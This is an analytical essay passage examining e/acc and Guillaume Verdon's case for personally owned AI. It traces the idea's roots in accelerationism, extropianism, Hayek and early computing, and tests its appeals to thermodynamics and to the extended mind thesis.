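In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, two theorists in Britain, published a manifesto for a left-wing accelerationism. They argued that capitalism now holds technology back and uses it for trivial gadgets, and that the left should take over automation and logistics to free people from drudgery. They accused Land of confusing speed with acceleration, since capitalism can move fast without leading to anything new. One of their models was Cybersyn, a Chilean project of the early 1970s that tried to coordinate nationalised factories over a telex network.

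Land replied that anything that can sustain acceleration must be capital, so a left accelerationism could never get far. Because this argument makes him right by definition, it has little value as a prediction.

E/acc seems to have taken almost nothing from Srnicek and Williams apart from the name. The two are nearly opposite on personal AI. In an e-flux essay, also from 2013, Williams complained that technology had ended up serving the liberal individual when it might have erased the personal altogether, whereas Verdon wants it to serve that individual better. Looking back in e-flux (2025), Noys wondered whether accelerationism had disappeared or only mutated, but still thought some of its questions were worth asking.

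The extropians are a closer match. Max More, a British-born philosopher who had moved to California, co-founded the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. He used the word "extropy" for a system's intelligence, order, energy and capacity to grow, as a rough opposite of entropy, or disorder. His principles included boundless expansion, self-transformation, "dynamic optimism" and spontaneous order. In the 2000s he proposed a "proactionary principle", which holds that people should be free to innovate and that regulators should consider what is lost when they prevent an invention. Philosophy for Life's *Accelerationism, amphetamine philosophy, and the Death Trip* calls accelerationism the much darker British cousin of extropianism.

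Much of this closely resembles e/acc, and the name of Verdon's company, Extropic, seems to refer to More's ideas. But a company name is weak evidence of his influence, and Verdon doesn't mention More in his interview with Hsu. The two also differ on longevity. More hopes to live indefinitely, and for years ran a company that freezes the dead in case future doctors can revive them. Verdon told Hsu's interviewers that he doesn't need to live forever and finds some people in the longevity movement egocentric.

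### Hayek and the price of tin

Verdon's case against central control closely resembles one that the economist Friedrich Hayek made in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). Hayek asked readers to suppose that tin has become scarce, either because a mine has closed or because somebody has found a new use for it. The price rises, so thousands of manufacturers use less tin or switch to something else, and hardly any of them need to know why it became scarce. A planner could do as well only by knowing what each manufacturer knows about its own workshop, and much of that knowledge is short-lived and hard to put into a report.

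Verdon told Hsu that a central body, however clever, gets a limited number of samples from its environment. He told Greer that because so few bits of information reach the top, only a few bits of control should come back down. His example was the Federal Reserve, which sets one interest rate and leaves the rest to companies. This is roughly Hayek's argument in engineering terms. The *Notes* make a stronger claim, that central control would fail even under total surveillance, because planners have to simplify the world into models that humans can understand.

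Verdon didn't name Hayek in either conversation, but he could easily have absorbed the argument from Land, from Andreessen, or from San Francisco in general. In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, Lê told Land that Land's old blog had made clear his debt to Austrian economists, including Hayek. Andreessen's manifesto also names Hayek.

AI may weaken this argument. Hayek assumed that local knowledge stays with the people who have it, but Marta tells her rented assistant about her son's diet, her budget and the fish that was too salty. If millions of households do the same, one company ends up with a great deal of the knowledge that Hayek thought no centre could collect, and its model can use that knowledge without simplifying it for a human planner. Someone who fears central planning therefore has a new reason to want Marta's AI in her own house, but can no longer assume that a central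 planner is bound to fail.

### The wasp and the fig tree

The engineers behind the personal AI idea were more interested in how slowly they worked than in capitalism. In 1957 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded what he did during hours he supposedly spent thinking. He spent about 85 per cent of that time getting ready to think by finding information, calculating, and plotting graphs that he understood at a glance once they were done.

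In "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960), J. C. R. Licklider proposed that people think in quick exchanges with a computer, which would do the preparatory work as they went. The human would set the goals, suggest hypotheses and judge the results, while the computer would do the routine work of testing the hypotheses. He compared the pair to a fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it, neither of which can reproduce without the other.

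Licklider wanted the computer to be closer to a colleague than an extension of the person. Tools had extended the arm and the eye for centuries, he wrote, while the human supplied all the initiative. He also warned of the opposite arrangement, in which people do only the jobs that nobody has managed to automate yet. An AI that does most of the thinking and hands Marta a shopping list would have failed by his standard, even if she owned it.

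Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, gave the more detailed account in "Augmenting Human Intellect" (1962). He wanted to increase people's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. In his view, that ability belongs to a system made up of a person and the language, tools and methods they have trained to use, and changing one part changes the others. To show this, he tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it, which was slow and clumsy. He pointed out that if all pencils had been like this, people would have written less and probably thought differently as a result.

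Engelbart's main example was an architect who alters a building plan on a screen while a computer, which he called a "clerk", works out the consequences of each change. The architect had to learn a lot to use the clerk. In 1968 Engelbart demonstrated a working system with a mouse, linked documents and shared editing. He expected people to improve along with their tools, whereas Verdon told Greer that the AI should adapt to its owner and didn't mention the owner having to learn anything.

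Neither Licklider nor Engelbart called for users to own the computer, because computers cost far too much at the time. Licklider imagined that people would connect by wire to "thinking centers", something like libraries, and share the cost, which in Verdon's terms means renting an assistant.

### Who holds the machine, the code and the keys

Cheap chips made it possible for individuals to own computers. From 1975 hobbyists could buy a computer as a kit, and they formed clubs to trade parts and programs. Owning a computer appealed to people who had had to ask for time on an employer's machine, because nobody could tell them what to run or log them off. Most of them cared more about this freedom than about theories of the intellect.

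Owning a machine did not guarantee control over its software. Around 1980 Richard Stallman, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to change a laser printer's software so that it would alert people waiting for their pages whenever it jammed. He had done this with an earlier printer, but the manufacturer of this one had withheld the source code, the version of a program that humans can read and edit. A researcher who had a copy refused to share it because he had signed a secrecy agreement. In 1983 Stallman announced a project to write an entire operating system that anyone could run, study, change and pass on. He called such software free, in the sense of free speech.

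By 2010 Stallman was warning that online services undo all this, because a program on somebody else's server does what the server's owner wants, regardless of its licence. Marta's rented assistant has this problem. An open-weight model mostly solves it, although she can learn much less from studying weights than from reading source code.

The cypherpunks, who started a mailing list in 1992, wanted to protect privacy with cryptography because they did not expect governments or companies to do it for them. Bitcoin, which appeared in 2009, grew out of their discussions. A bitcoin owner has a private key, a very long secret number, and uses it to sign payments. The network accepts any payment with a valid signature, so whoever knows the number controls the coins. Many people let an exchange keep the key, which leaves them with only the exchange's promise. Bitcoin users warn against this with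 the slogan "not your keys, not your coins". In 2014 Mt. Gox, then the best-known exchange, collapsed and customers lost hundreds of thousands of bitcoins.

By 2024 people who work on AI had adapted the cryptocurrency slogan "not your keys, not your coins" to "not your weights, not your brain", which is nearly Verdon's position. The comparison holds in one respect: if a company has the only copy of what Marta's AI has learned about her, it can withhold that copy, as an exchange can withhold coins. But the comparison is also misleading, because only one person can spend a coin, whereas a million people can hold the same weights. Marta's copy of a public model therefore gives her independence but no advantage over anyone. Self-reliance carries the same risk in both cases. People have lost fortunes by losing a key, and Marta could lose ten years of a model's learning by damaging a drive.

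The evidence that Verdon drew on these traditions is mixed. He told Hsu that e/acc supports open source, a more business-friendly offshoot of Stallman's movement, as an imperfect way to spread AI power. In a footnote to the *Notes*, Beff and bayeslord also wrote with some excitement about "network states", online communities that would compete for members and money under their own rules. That idea comes from Balaji Srinivasan, a cryptocurrency investor. The only evidence that Verdon drew on Licklider and Engelbart is that his ideas resemble theirs. His phrase "symbiotic outcome" sounds like Licklider, but biologists used "symbiosis" first, and Verdon says he takes inspiration from biology.

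### Can the human stay in charge?

Land sees humans as a temporary stage in the development of intelligence, whereas Engelbart thought the point of a computer was what its user could do with it. The *Notes* dismiss human-centred hopes as anthropocentric, which would include Engelbart's. Verdon drew on both traditions in a 2026 interview, sometimes within minutes of each other.

The two ideas are easier to combine over a short period than a long one. Licklider conceded that machines would probably outdo people at thinking in the distant future. His symbiosis was for the time before that, which he guessed might last ten years or five hundred and expected to be the most creative and exciting in history. Accelerationism conflicts with this because accelerationists are trying to shorten that period.

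For a while, human-machine teams looked stronger at chess than either humans or machines alone. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament in which grandmasters could also use computers. Chess programs have since improved so much that a human partner adds little or nothing. If the same happens in business, a firm that waits for a person to approve each decision will lose to one that doesn't, and the competition Verdon recommends will push owners out of the partnership with AI that he wants for them.

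Chess has a fixed definition of winning, but Marta decides what counts as a good dinner. Even an AI a thousand times cleverer than she is would have to find out from her. Licklider gave this kind of decision to the human, and that role could last much longer than any advantage people have at calculation. So a personal AI may keep its owner at the centre in matters of the owner's taste and values, but it is much less likely to do so where rivals compete towards a fixed goal, such as profit.

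### One family or several?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres give a different account of where these ideas came from. They group transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism under the acronym TESCREAL. In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, they argued that these movements share members, funders and a hope of using technology to create superior beings, and that this hope drives the race to build AGI. They trace the hope to twentieth-century eugenics, partly through the biologist Julian Huxley, who promoted both eugenics and the word "transhumanism". They would prefer engineers to build systems for specific tasks, which people can test properly.

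Torres treats e/acc as a variant of TESCREAL, though the acronym has no letter for it, and sees the fight between e/acc and the doomers as an internal dispute. Both sides expect AGI to transform the cosmos and disagree mostly about how likely it is to kill everyone first.

There is evidence for the overlap. Yudkowsky and Hal Finney both argued about the future on the extropians' mailing list in the 1990s. Finney was a cypherpunk who wrote about electronic cash for *Extropy* in 1993 and received the first bitcoin payment in 2009. Some of the forerunners of doomers, accelerationists and cryptocurrency enthusiasts were therefore reading the same mailing list. Verdon also told Hsu, whose company screens embryos for genetic risks, that he was a big fan of such work and would like AI to guide changes to the human genome. Gebru and Torres could fairly cite this. Defenders of embryo screening reply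 that parents choosing for themselves is very different from a state sterilising people by force.

Others have objected to the whole TESCREAL grouping. In 2023, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, both left-wing futurists, compared it to a conspiracy theory and complained that it ignores transhumanism's socialist and feminist strands. Ozy Brennan argued in the magazine *Asterisk* that it lumps together groups that disagree about a great deal. Andreessen instead added "TESCREAList" to his profile on X.

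Shared intellectual origins can explain why Verdon and Yudkowsky both take superintelligence seriously, when most people in 2000 did not. They don't establish whether either man is right, and they offer little guidance on policy, since Verdon wants to speed up AI development and Yudkowsky wants to stop it. These shared origins also don't include Engelbart and Stallman, so they explain Verdon's wish to accelerate much better than his wish for everyone to own an AI.

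There is still little academic work on e/acc as an ideology. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) describes e/acc, transhumanism and the "Californian Ideology" (a 1990s label for Silicon Valley's mixture of free markets and personal liberation) as expressions of a broader belief that technology is the best way to solve almost any problem. In his account, e/acc turns that belief into a moral duty to accelerate. He coded, sentence by sentence, 14 texts that leading figures in AI published between 2017 and 2025, and scored how far each one supported or resisted the belief. The writers' views varied widely and became more polarised after the release of ChatGPT. They often admitted a risk and then offered more technology as the answer.

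Verdon answers the dangers of technology with more technology when he says that the antidote to harmful AI is better AI, and arguably also when he calls for everyone to own a model. This doesn't show that he is wrong. Encryption was the same kind of answer to online eavesdropping, and it worked quite well.

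## Does the appeal to physics support personal ownership?

Verdon thinks his opponents rely too much on words. He told Hsu that bad assumptions are easy to hide in ordinary language, and he regards only the laws of physics as fundamental starting assumptions. He claims to derive a measure of progress, a reason to accelerate and a preference for variety over central control from these laws. If he is right, people might have a reason to own their AI that doesn't depend on their politics.

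### Energy that can do work

Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do useful work. At a constant temperature, physicists define it as

F = U − TS

Here U is the system's internal energy, T its absolute temperature and S its entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements would look the same from outside. A bathtub of water at room temperature contains far more energy than a phone battery, but it can't charge a phone because the water is already in equilibrium with the room. If a chemical reaction lowers U by 100 joules and raises TS by 40, F falls by 140 joules, which is the most work the reaction can do. Living things need a steady supply of free energy to maintain their structure, and Marta's family gets it from food.

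In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks, in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*, connected wasted work with irreversibility. *Fluctuation Theorems* (2007), a review of the field, gives his relation in a form equivalent to this:

P(W, forwards) ÷ P(−W, backwards) = e^((W − ΔF)/kT)

P stands for probability, W is the work done on a system, and kT is roughly the energy of a molecule's random motion. ΔF is the change in free energy, which equals the work a reversible process would need (*What is a Fluctuation Theorem?*, 2026). W − ΔF is therefore the wasted work.

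Suppose a biologist pulls open a hairpin, a small folded loop of RNA, and this raises its free energy by 50 kT. Under the Crooks relation, pulls that take 55 kT of work will be e⁵, or about 148, times as common as refoldings that give 55 kT back. *The Crooks relation and its connection to the detailed balance principle* (2010) reports that experimenters have used this relation to measure the free energy of RNA hairpins.

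For everyday objects, the ratio is extreme. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about e/acc's physics, uses the example of a billiard shot. Friction turns about a joule of the shot's energy into heat, which is more than 10²⁰ times kT, so nobody will ever see the shot run backwards.

Crooks compared a process with the same process in reverse. His relation doesn't rank different futures, so it can't show by itself that the universe tends towards futures full of life.

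### What England worked out

E/acc's appeal to physics draws on the work of the physicist Jeremy England, which Beff and bayeslord mention in the *Notes*. They say that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy.

England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, considered a bacterium in warm broth that divides in about twenty minutes. He asked how likely it was that the reverse would happen, with one of the two cells turning back into the food it was made from. The less likely this is, the more entropy the division has to produce. If each replicator makes copies at a rate g and turns back into its ingredients at a rate δ, his result becomes

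entropy produced per copy ≥ ln(g/δ)

in units of Boltzmann's constant, the k in kT. A replicator that copies itself quickly, or lasts a long time, has to pay more. The heat has to come from energy stored in the ingredients or from work that something outside does, as *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) points out.

England estimated that an *E. coli* cell has 1.6 billion peptide bonds, the links in its proteins, and that each would last about 600 years in water. By his estimate, the cell releases less than three times the minimum possible heat. He also looked at an RNA molecule that copies itself in an hour. The copying reaction must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and it releases about 10. DNA couldn't copy itself that fast using the same reaction, because it is so durable that the reaction would have to release 16.

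This is a minimum energy requirement, and exceeding it doesn't make replication faster. England did not claim that burning more energy makes an organism succeed, and he was impressed by how little *E. coli* wastes. He also pointed out that atoms contain no "self" to replicate until an observer decides what counts as a copy.

Physicists disagree about how far the result applies even to bacteria. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, considered it a serious analysis based on credible principles, and noted that it implies a replicator that gives off more heat has the potential to grow faster. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argued that no such law can exist. He extended England's formula to a population of n replicators and found that each copy would have to produce entropy of at least ln(g/δ) + ln n. This minimum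 would rise without limit as the population grew, which is impossible. He attributed the mistake to the assumption that replicators turn back into their ingredients at a steady rate. A dead bacterium instead decays into waste, and the physics of that decay need not be related to the physics of growth.

The *Notes* are closer to a later paper, "Statistical Physics of Adaptation", in which England and his colleagues did compare different futures. They studied a system that stays at a steady temperature while an outside source, such as sunlight, continuously supplies energy. According to *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, four things determine which of two outcomes is more likely: how close each is to thermal equilibrium, how easily the system can move there and back, how much energy it dissipates on the way, and how much that amount varies between routes. Higher dissipation favours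 an outcome only if the other three are equal. The *Notes* mention only one of the four, dissipation.

The omission matters because the other conditions often determine the outcome. Mercury absorbs and re-radiates roughly as much sunlight as the Earth, because it is much smaller but much closer to the Sun, and nothing lives there. Verdon told Fridman that the universe "wants to produce more entropy" and that people produce far more heat than a rock of the same mass. The comparison with a rock is correct, but bare soil turns sunlight into heat about as well as a tree does. The theory also doesn't apply to the universe as a whole, which has no known outside source of energy. And if the aim were to produce entropy, throwing everything into a large black hole would produce far more than life could.

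### Two kinds of free energy

Verdon also relies on active inference, Friston's theory of how living things predict and steer their surroundings. If Marta expects to smell bread but smells smoke, she can revise her beliefs about the oven, and she can also turn it off. The MIT Press Podcast's *Kathryn Nave, "A Drive to Survive"* (2026) describes active inference as minimising inputs that conflict with what a system expects. In the version Verdon gave Hsu, anything that lasts must avoid fatal surprises, so it must get smarter as its world gets more complicated. He says this goes together with capturing more free energy.

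Friston calls the quantity that organisms minimise "free energy" too, because the formulas look alike. But his measures how badly a set of beliefs fits the evidence, while the thermodynamic kind is measured in joules. An organism can sometimes keep the first low without taking in much of the second. Someone who eats the same dinner at the same time every night, for example, has few surprises and uses little energy. Friston's supporters would reply that most creatures need to explore in order to survive, which is reasonable, but it doesn't follow that they need ever more energy. Verdon said he is working with people from Friston's lab on papers that will set out the framework formally. Those papers would have to show why minimising Friston's free energy requires using ever more energy.

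### Progress in watts

The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed his ranking in 1964, with three broad types of civilisation. Carl Sagan later turned them into a continuous scale:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

In Carl Sagan's version of the Kardashev scale, a civilisation's score is K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10, where P is the power it uses in watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, whose logarithm is 13.3, so K is about 0.73. Using ten times as much power would raise K only to 0.83, and would take about 116 years at 2 per cent growth a year. A score of 1 requires 10¹⁶ watts, about 500 times what people use now. Hsu imagined aliens returning to find that humans had captured half the Sun's output, which would put K slightly above 2, and Verdon agreed that this is the kind of thing e/acc wants.

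Later in the same interview, however, Verdon gave Hsu's colleague Lei Huang a different measure. He said that "the ultimate good" is a civilisation's total intelligence, which he calculates by multiplying its power use by its intelligence per watt. He hopes to make computing 10,000 times more efficient. If he succeeded and power use stayed the same, this second measure would rise 10,000-fold, but the civilisation's Kardashev rating, K, wouldn't change. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, whereas Verdon guessed that Anthropic's Mythos might need a megawatt. By that guess, Mythos adds 50,000 times as much as a brain does to the power counted on the Kardashev scale, although Verdon thinks some people are still smarter than Mythos in many ways.

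### From a tendency to a duty

The argument from physics to "accelerate or die" is fairly short. Anything that lasts has to capture free energy, and in a changing world it has to keep getting better at doing so or lose out to rivals that do. So people who want a place in the future should build, grow and adapt, and the energy they capture shows how well they are doing.

Capturing more energy can help a group survive, but survival and energy capture are different things. A country that refused electricity would soon be at the mercy of its neighbours, yet microbes deep under the seabed survive for extraordinarily long periods on almost no energy. Hsu joked that people can always join the Amish, who are an awkward case for Verdon's earlier claim that being an accelerationist gives a person "a literal evolutionary advantage". The Amish refuse much modern technology, but their numbers in North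 America have more than doubled since 2000, and they seem to be passing on their genes and ideas faster than the founders of San Francisco start-ups. They do depend on the society around them for defence and medicine, so they aren't a model for everyone.

Even a real law of nature only describes what happens, so it doesn't imply a duty without a premise about what is worth wanting. Philosophers call this the is-ought problem. The *Notes* say that e/acc follows the "will of the universe". A reader replied underneath with the example of a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because the nitrogen, carbon and phosphorus in her body will be so useful to younger living things.

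Verdon could answer that he only means that people who want to persist should accelerate. He sometimes puts it that way, and it avoids the objection. But then the reason to accelerate comes from what people want, and many want to persist as human beings with grandchildren, which is more specific than wanting to contribute to whatever survives.

Verdon also told Hsu that "you don't actually have the power to stop progress," which makes it odd to campaign for progress. He answers that the outcome is fixed, but people can still decide to "not shoot yourself in the foot or cause unnecessary suffering" on the way. He thinks individuals can change the timing too, and guesses that without him Extropic's technology might have taken another twenty years to appear.

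This is coherent for the universe as a whole over a very long time. It is less convincing for the Earth, since Verdon also describes a future in which the doomers win, progress stops and an asteroid wipes everyone out. He told Fridman that the world is too chaotic for anyone to calculate the probability of doom, but also that the future will be "better and grander statistically". Both claims could be true, because physicists can sometimes predict averages in chaotic systems, but they can't measure whether a future is "better".

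### Pleasure, pain and the oven

Rationalists have asked Verdon why he wants to maximise suffering. He responds by asking what suffering is, arguing that physics has no objective measure of it. He told Hsu that pleasure and pain are a "biased and noisy estimator" of whether a creature will persist. In his account, pain usually means danger, and a break-up hurts because it lowers the chance of having children. He says people who maximise pleasure itself end up with slot machines, TikTok and drugs. He would rather measure persistence directly, and he compares critics who call this inhuman to those who attacked Galileo for saying the Earth was not the centre of the universe.

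Verdon is right that pleasure can mislead, and many philosophers agree, for reasons unrelated to thermodynamics, that it isn't the only good. But explaining why creatures feel pain doesn't show that pain matters only as a warning. A dentist's patient wants an anaesthetic despite being in no danger. Verdon also cites "unnecessary suffering" as a reason to choose one route to the future over another, so he seems to need the concept of suffering too.

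Energy use is a poor guide to value too. If Marta leaves her oven on all night, she uses more energy and nobody is better off. Verdon would probably say this doesn't count, because he means energy used to sustain and grow civilisation. Somebody then has to judge which uses do that, and they can't do so by measuring energy alone.

Energy matters a great deal to people who have too little of it to cook, keep warm or refrigerate medicine. The benefit may shrink after that. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that economic activity is closely tied to energy use, but that extra income does little for wellbeing once people's needs are met. Some economists dispute this and find that happiness keeps rising with income, though each extra dollar adds less. On either view, a tenfold rise in power would not make life ten times better.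 Verdon gave Fridman a more humane reason for growth, a responsibility to the many future people a larger civilisation could support. That may be a good reason, but it depends on the value of those people's lives rather than on the amount of energy used.

### Many minds or one winner

The part of the argument most relevant to personal AI is about variety. In the *Notes*, Beff and bayeslord appeal to a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. As they state it, a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members, though strictly only the heritable part of the variance counts. If all the members are alike, selection has no effect. Verdon applies this to companies, cultures and technologies, and the reasoning seems to favour a world with millions of independent minds, each trying something different.

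It would also explain why he wants a personal AI to keep learning. A million households running identical copies of one open-weight model add very little variety. If each copy learns from its owner, the copies diverge, and Marta's copy might find a way to make gluten-free dumplings that no other copy has tried.

But selection reduces the variation it depends on. Suppose two AI models start with equal numbers of users, and one gains 10 per cent a year and the other 30. Within thirty years the second has 99 per cent of the users, leaving almost no variance. Fisher's theorem describes how a population gets fitter while this happens, but it does not guarantee that new competitors will appear. In July 2026 an OpenAI researcher known as roon made a similar objection to Verdon's picture, arguing that one superior replicator could take nearly everything.

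The history of life gives some support to both men. All life that biologists have studied seems to descend from a single common ancestor, so any rivals it had left no known descendants. Its own descendants include oaks, whales and mushrooms. One replicator can take over and variety can return afterwards, but that doesn't help the rivals that died out.

Verdon replies that the world keeps changing, so a single rigid system eventually fails. That may be true, but a system with a single owner needn't be rigid. A company could run a million different models, keep the ones that do well and delete the others, getting much of the benefit of variety without anyone else owning one.

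He also told Fridman that he expects AI to break up into smaller systems that work together, close to where the information comes from, because a single centre can't absorb it all. This is a decent engineering reason to put an AI in Marta's kitchen, but a company that sells smart speakers could also put one there and keep control of it.

### Who uses the energy

The Kardashev scale gives the same score whether people or machines use the power. The *Notes* accept this and declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". They also say there is no need to worry about unconscious machines taking over, because conscious ones would have an evolutionary advantage, but they offer no evidence for this. If this claim is wrong, a galaxy of unconscious machines could score very highly.

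Hendrycks agrees that AI is evolving but thinks natural selection will favour AIs over people and could drive people extinct. When Fridman raised this argument, Verdon answered that people are doing the selecting, since companies run the models that customers find useful, much as people once turned wolves into dogs. He also doubted that AI alone would beat humans and AI together.

The comparison with domesticating wolves is a fair description of the AI market today. But people could domesticate wolves because they were cleverer than wolves and controlled the food. The comparison gets weaker as AI gets more capable, and the growth Verdon recommends makes AI more capable sooner.

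Hsu suggested to Verdon that some people don't want humans to disappear, however impressive their successors, and that nothing could compensate them for it. Verdon said he understood this, since evolution has given everybody a bias towards their own genes and ideas, but he asked people to take a wider view. Facts about energy can't show that they should, or that a parent is wrong to care more about her son than about the average child.

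### Where the case for ownership comes from

The introduction to Reason's interview about a Second Amendment for AI quotes Beff Jezos on "the thermodynamic god that created us". That appeal to physics has little to do with personal ownership of AI. If civilisations are scored by energy use, one whose dictator owns the world's only AI and uses it to capture all the Sun's power scores far higher than one on another planet where free citizens run their own models from rooftop panels.

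Verdon would say that the dictator could never get that far, because central control stifles discovery. He may be right, but that is a claim about institutions, which historians and economists are better placed to test than physicists. It also makes freedom valuable only as long as it works better than central control.

He doesn't seem to believe that himself. When he described a world government controlling everyone through a single AI, he told Hsu, "I would rather die than let that outcome happen". Somebody who cared only about persistence would have no reason to say this unless he was certain the regime would collapse. Verdon evidently thinks people are entitled to run their own lives, and that nobody should have that much power over them. He can argue from those two premises that Marta should be allowed to own her AI. Plenty of people who have never heard of Crooks accept both premises,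 and would have no reason to reject them if England's work turned out to be wrong.

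## Can an AI model be part of someone's mind?

When Verdon calls a personal AI an extension of its owner, he might only mean that it makes her more capable, as a bicycle does. Or he might mean that it becomes part of her mind in the same sense that her memory is. This stronger claim is the extended mind thesis, which Verdon didn't argue for in his interviews. Philosophers have debated it since 1998, and for most of that time their example was a notebook.

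### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, started from the video game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Turning a shape in the head takes about a second. Turning it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, and players often press the button just to see whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagined a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would probably call the implant's work part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers saw no important difference between the implant and the button except that the implant is inside the skull.

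"The Extended Mind," a 1998 paper by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, argues that when something outside the head does a job we would call thinking if it happened inside the head, it is part of the thinking. Philosophers call this the parity principle.

Their more famous example is about belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and goes too. Inga surely believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers said that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as her memory guides hers. In their view, if he had written 51st Street by mistake, his belief would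 have been different even if his brain had been the same.

A sceptic could say that Otto only believes that the address is in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers replied that this adds a needless step to every explanation of what he does, just as it would be needless to explain Inga's trip by her beliefs about her own memory. They allowed that conscious experience may depend on the brain alone. Clark's name comes first on the paper because he believed the thesis more strongly than Chalmers did.

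Not everything that a person looks up counts as a belief. Clark and Chalmers picked out four features of Otto's case:

1. The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds there.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, which is why it is there.

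The fourth test in "The Extended Mind" (1998) is that the person consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past. Andy Clark and David Chalmers were unsure about this test because people may pick up some beliefs without noticing. They expected the internet to fail several of their tests for most people.

### Coupled to a mind or part of it?

The American philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argued that Clark and Chalmers had made a simple mistake, because something can be closely and constantly connected to a mind without being part of it. They joked that, on Clark's view, a pencil thinks that two and two make four because it is connected to a mathematician.

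Clark answered that the pencil, like any single brain cell, doesn't do sums by itself, and that the question is whether the whole system of person, pencil and paper does them. He is right that the original argument rested on what the notebook does for Otto as well as on his always having it with him. But this means the argument depends heavily on how much a notebook resembles a memory.

Adams and Aizawa argued that thoughts are very different from ink on paper, which means something only because people have agreed how to read it. Thoughts, they said, have their meaning without anybody's agreement. Clark replied that people can picture a Venn diagram in their heads, and that its circles still get their meaning from convention.

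In *The Write Kind of Memory*, an undergraduate journal article, Popple (2026) agrees that something is mental because of its role, not its location. But she argues that Otto's notebook and Inga's memory have different roles, because human memory reconstructs the past and a notebook doesn't. If Inga's recollection of the address clashes with something else she knows, she may correct it without trying, whereas Otto's entry stays wrong until he crosses it out.

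Many later defenders of the thesis accept such differences. According to *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), this "second wave" holds that a tool can extend the mind by complementing the brain, without working like it. This makes it easier for an AI to qualify, but the parity principle, which was the main reason to believe the thesis, gives it much less support once the tool no longer has to do what a brain does.

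Opponents of the extended mind thesis often prefer a weaker view, embedded cognition, which holds that tools can support thinking, and people can depend on them heavily, but they are not part of the mind. As *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains, only extended mind theorists hold that some of a thinker's surroundings are literally parts of her mind. For example, someone may be unable to read without glasses, but few people would call the glasses part of her understanding of the page.

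It is hard to imagine an experiment that would settle whether an AI model can be part of someone's mind. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, point out that philosophers can often describe the same tool either as part of a mental process or as an outside influence on it.

### Marta's AI takes the test

A notebook that Marta had filled and carried for years would pass all four tests. An AI has more trouble, whoever owns it.

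| Condition | Marta's notebook | Rented assistant | Personal AI that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constantly there | Yes | Yes, until the company withdraws it | Yes, if she can reach her machine from the shops |
| Easy to use | Yes | Yes | Yes, if her hardware is fast enough |
| Automatically trusted | Yes | For some things | For some things |
| Accepted in the past | Yes | Only what she told it | Only what she told it |

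The rented assistant may even do better on the first test, since a phone app is probably within Marta's reach more often than a computer in her kitchen. The company could withdraw the assistant, but Clark and Chalmers did not require guaranteed access. Otto and Inga still have their beliefs even though somebody could steal his notebook and a surgeon could tamper with her brain.

Trust is a bigger problem. Otto doesn't check his notebook, but Marta ought to check what a model tells her about nitrite. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that a language model used well is "consulted, not extended", and that teams of people and AI go wrong mainly when people accept its answers automatically. This is awkward for Verdon, because the more sensibly Marta uses her AI, the weaker the case that it is part of her mind.

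Marta could trust her AI selectively. Clark and Chalmers thought that a waiter might store a regular customer's beliefs about the customer's favourite meals, and presumably no other beliefs. Marta might accept what her AI tells her about last week's dinners without a thought, and still look up the nitrite. Then only some of what the AI does would be a candidate for being part of her.

The fourth test narrows this further. Marta once told the AI that her son can't eat gluten, and the note it saved is as good a candidate as anything in Otto's notebook. A new recipe is a weaker candidate because she has never seen it, and so is anything a model has learned from her habits without her saying it, such as the swimming lessons. So online learning, which Verdon wants so much, produces the material that fits the original account worst. A plain file of notes fits best, and a rented assistant can have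 one too.

Dropping the fourth condition would let in the learned material, but also information planted by someone else. Clark and Chalmers asked whether Otto would believe something that another person had slipped into his notebook, and left the question open. Suppose a company changes Marta's assistant overnight so that it favours one brand of stock cube, and she automatically trusts it on such things. Without the fourth condition, she seems to have already acquired a belief that the company chose, but it is more natural to say that the company is about to mislead her.

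### A memory, a skill or another person?

Much of what a model does isn't remembering. Marta's AI can write a recipe that nobody has written before, and neither she nor the AI can explain exactly how it did so. In this respect the model resembles a skill, since a good baker often can't explain how she knows that the dough needs more water. A model's opacity therefore doesn't by itself prevent it from being part of someone's mind.

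In 2019 José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold introduced the term "AI extender" for a tool that does part of its user's thinking but doesn't act on its own. Telakivi and colleagues give the example of a taxi driver who always has a navigation app on and doesn't question it as long as all seems well. She has become very good at getting around the city but would have almost no sense of direction without the app. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* prefers "AI extender" to "extended mind" for language models, because a tool can be an extender without its user trusting it automatically.

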